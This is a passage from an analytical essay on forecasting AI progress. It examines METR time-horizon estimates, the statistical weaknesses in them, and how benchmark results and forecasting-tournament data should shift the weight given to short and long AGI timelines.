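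*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. It compares METR-style time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons inferred from the models' benchmark results are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's horizons are more than 110 times both. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months of progress. Naam says the gap is growing. The benchmark horizons are estimated from a general capability index instead of measured directly, and the companies may define a task differently from METR. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by definitions alone.

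### The current trend and what METR can still measure

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from it, at which horizons would grow about tenfold a year. At the long-run doubling time of 210 days, they would grow a little more than threefold.

Models did much worse on the longer and more open-ended tasks that the update adds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR had AI models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A computer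 can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way, but an AI would have to choose well to fully automate research.

The time horizon itself has become harder to estimate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its older tasks were becoming too easy to separate the best models, so the results depended more on the method of analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings from people and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement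 than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift a structural model's forecast of when the horizon reaches a known threshold by only about four months.

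Errors in the shape of the trend matter far more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data. They fit about equally well but make very different predictions about the future, so fit gives a forecaster little reason to choose one over the others. Randomly varying the parameters of one model would not reveal these differences.

### From short-range records to weights

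Forecasters who relied on long-run averages almost always underestimated how fast AI would progress. The best way to fix a consistent bias like this is to correct the forecast itself. In the frost study, correcting each source helped much more than pooling them. For AI, this would mean shifting base-rate forecasts of near-term progress to earlier dates before giving them any weight. The climate forecasts suggest that the same correction would not suit every technology.

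The sharp forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* was too fast on time horizons and coding scores in 2025 and too slow on revenue and AI-driven research in 2026. An August model from the same team gave less than 4% probability to an outcome that probably occurred by November. Shifting the dates would not fix both kinds of error. The forecasts were too narrow, and pooling them with a broad forecast would widen the range. But the August model missed because it predicted progress that was too slow, so pooling it with a base rate that assumes even slower progress would have made the miss worse. In that case, the broad forecast must also allow for faster progress.

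Neither kind of error helps much in deciding how to weight forecasts of distant dates. Benchmark results can justify changing the weights only if people who forecast different dates also expected different benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey they did to some extent, but Epoch AI points out that they need not. Lifland expects AGI soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high scores mean AGI is closer, so both could have predicted the 2025 results correctly.

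The four XPT results show how much this matters. The table below treats the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities as if they belonged to the invented sharp and broad forecasts, respectively, starting from equal weights. The first two rows use the ratios worked out earlier. The third assumes that half of the people who hold the broad forecast's dates expected AI scores to rise as quickly as the experts expected, and the other half agreed with the superforecasters. Under that assumption, using the tournament's average probabilities, the broad camp assigned the results a probability of about 17%, compared with 24.6% for the sharp camp.

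| How we read the four results | Ratio | Sharp forecast's weight | Arrival within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent tests | 65 | 98.5% | 89% |
| One shared test | 3.7 | 79% | 72% |
| One shared test, and half of the broad camp expected high scores | 1.4 | 59% | 56% |

The third reading, which barely changes the weights, is the closest to the AI Digest survey, where people with early dates and people with late dates were about equally accurate. The XPT also supports this reading, since the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

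Reactions to METR's November report show that the same evidence gives less support to forecasts that reach further beyond what was observed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report is the main base-rate forecast of AGI, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he updates strongly toward AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately toward automated research then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. A roughly twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest claims that such a shortage would stop progress, but it does not rule out a shortage that appears later.

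The case for raising a sharp forecast's weight is strongest for milestones a year or two away that resemble the tasks METR already measures. Every forecast scored so far covered three years or less, except for the few long-range ones whose milestones arrived sooner than forecast. The broad forecast puts 63% of its probability more than twenty years away, and no result since 2022 has tested that part.
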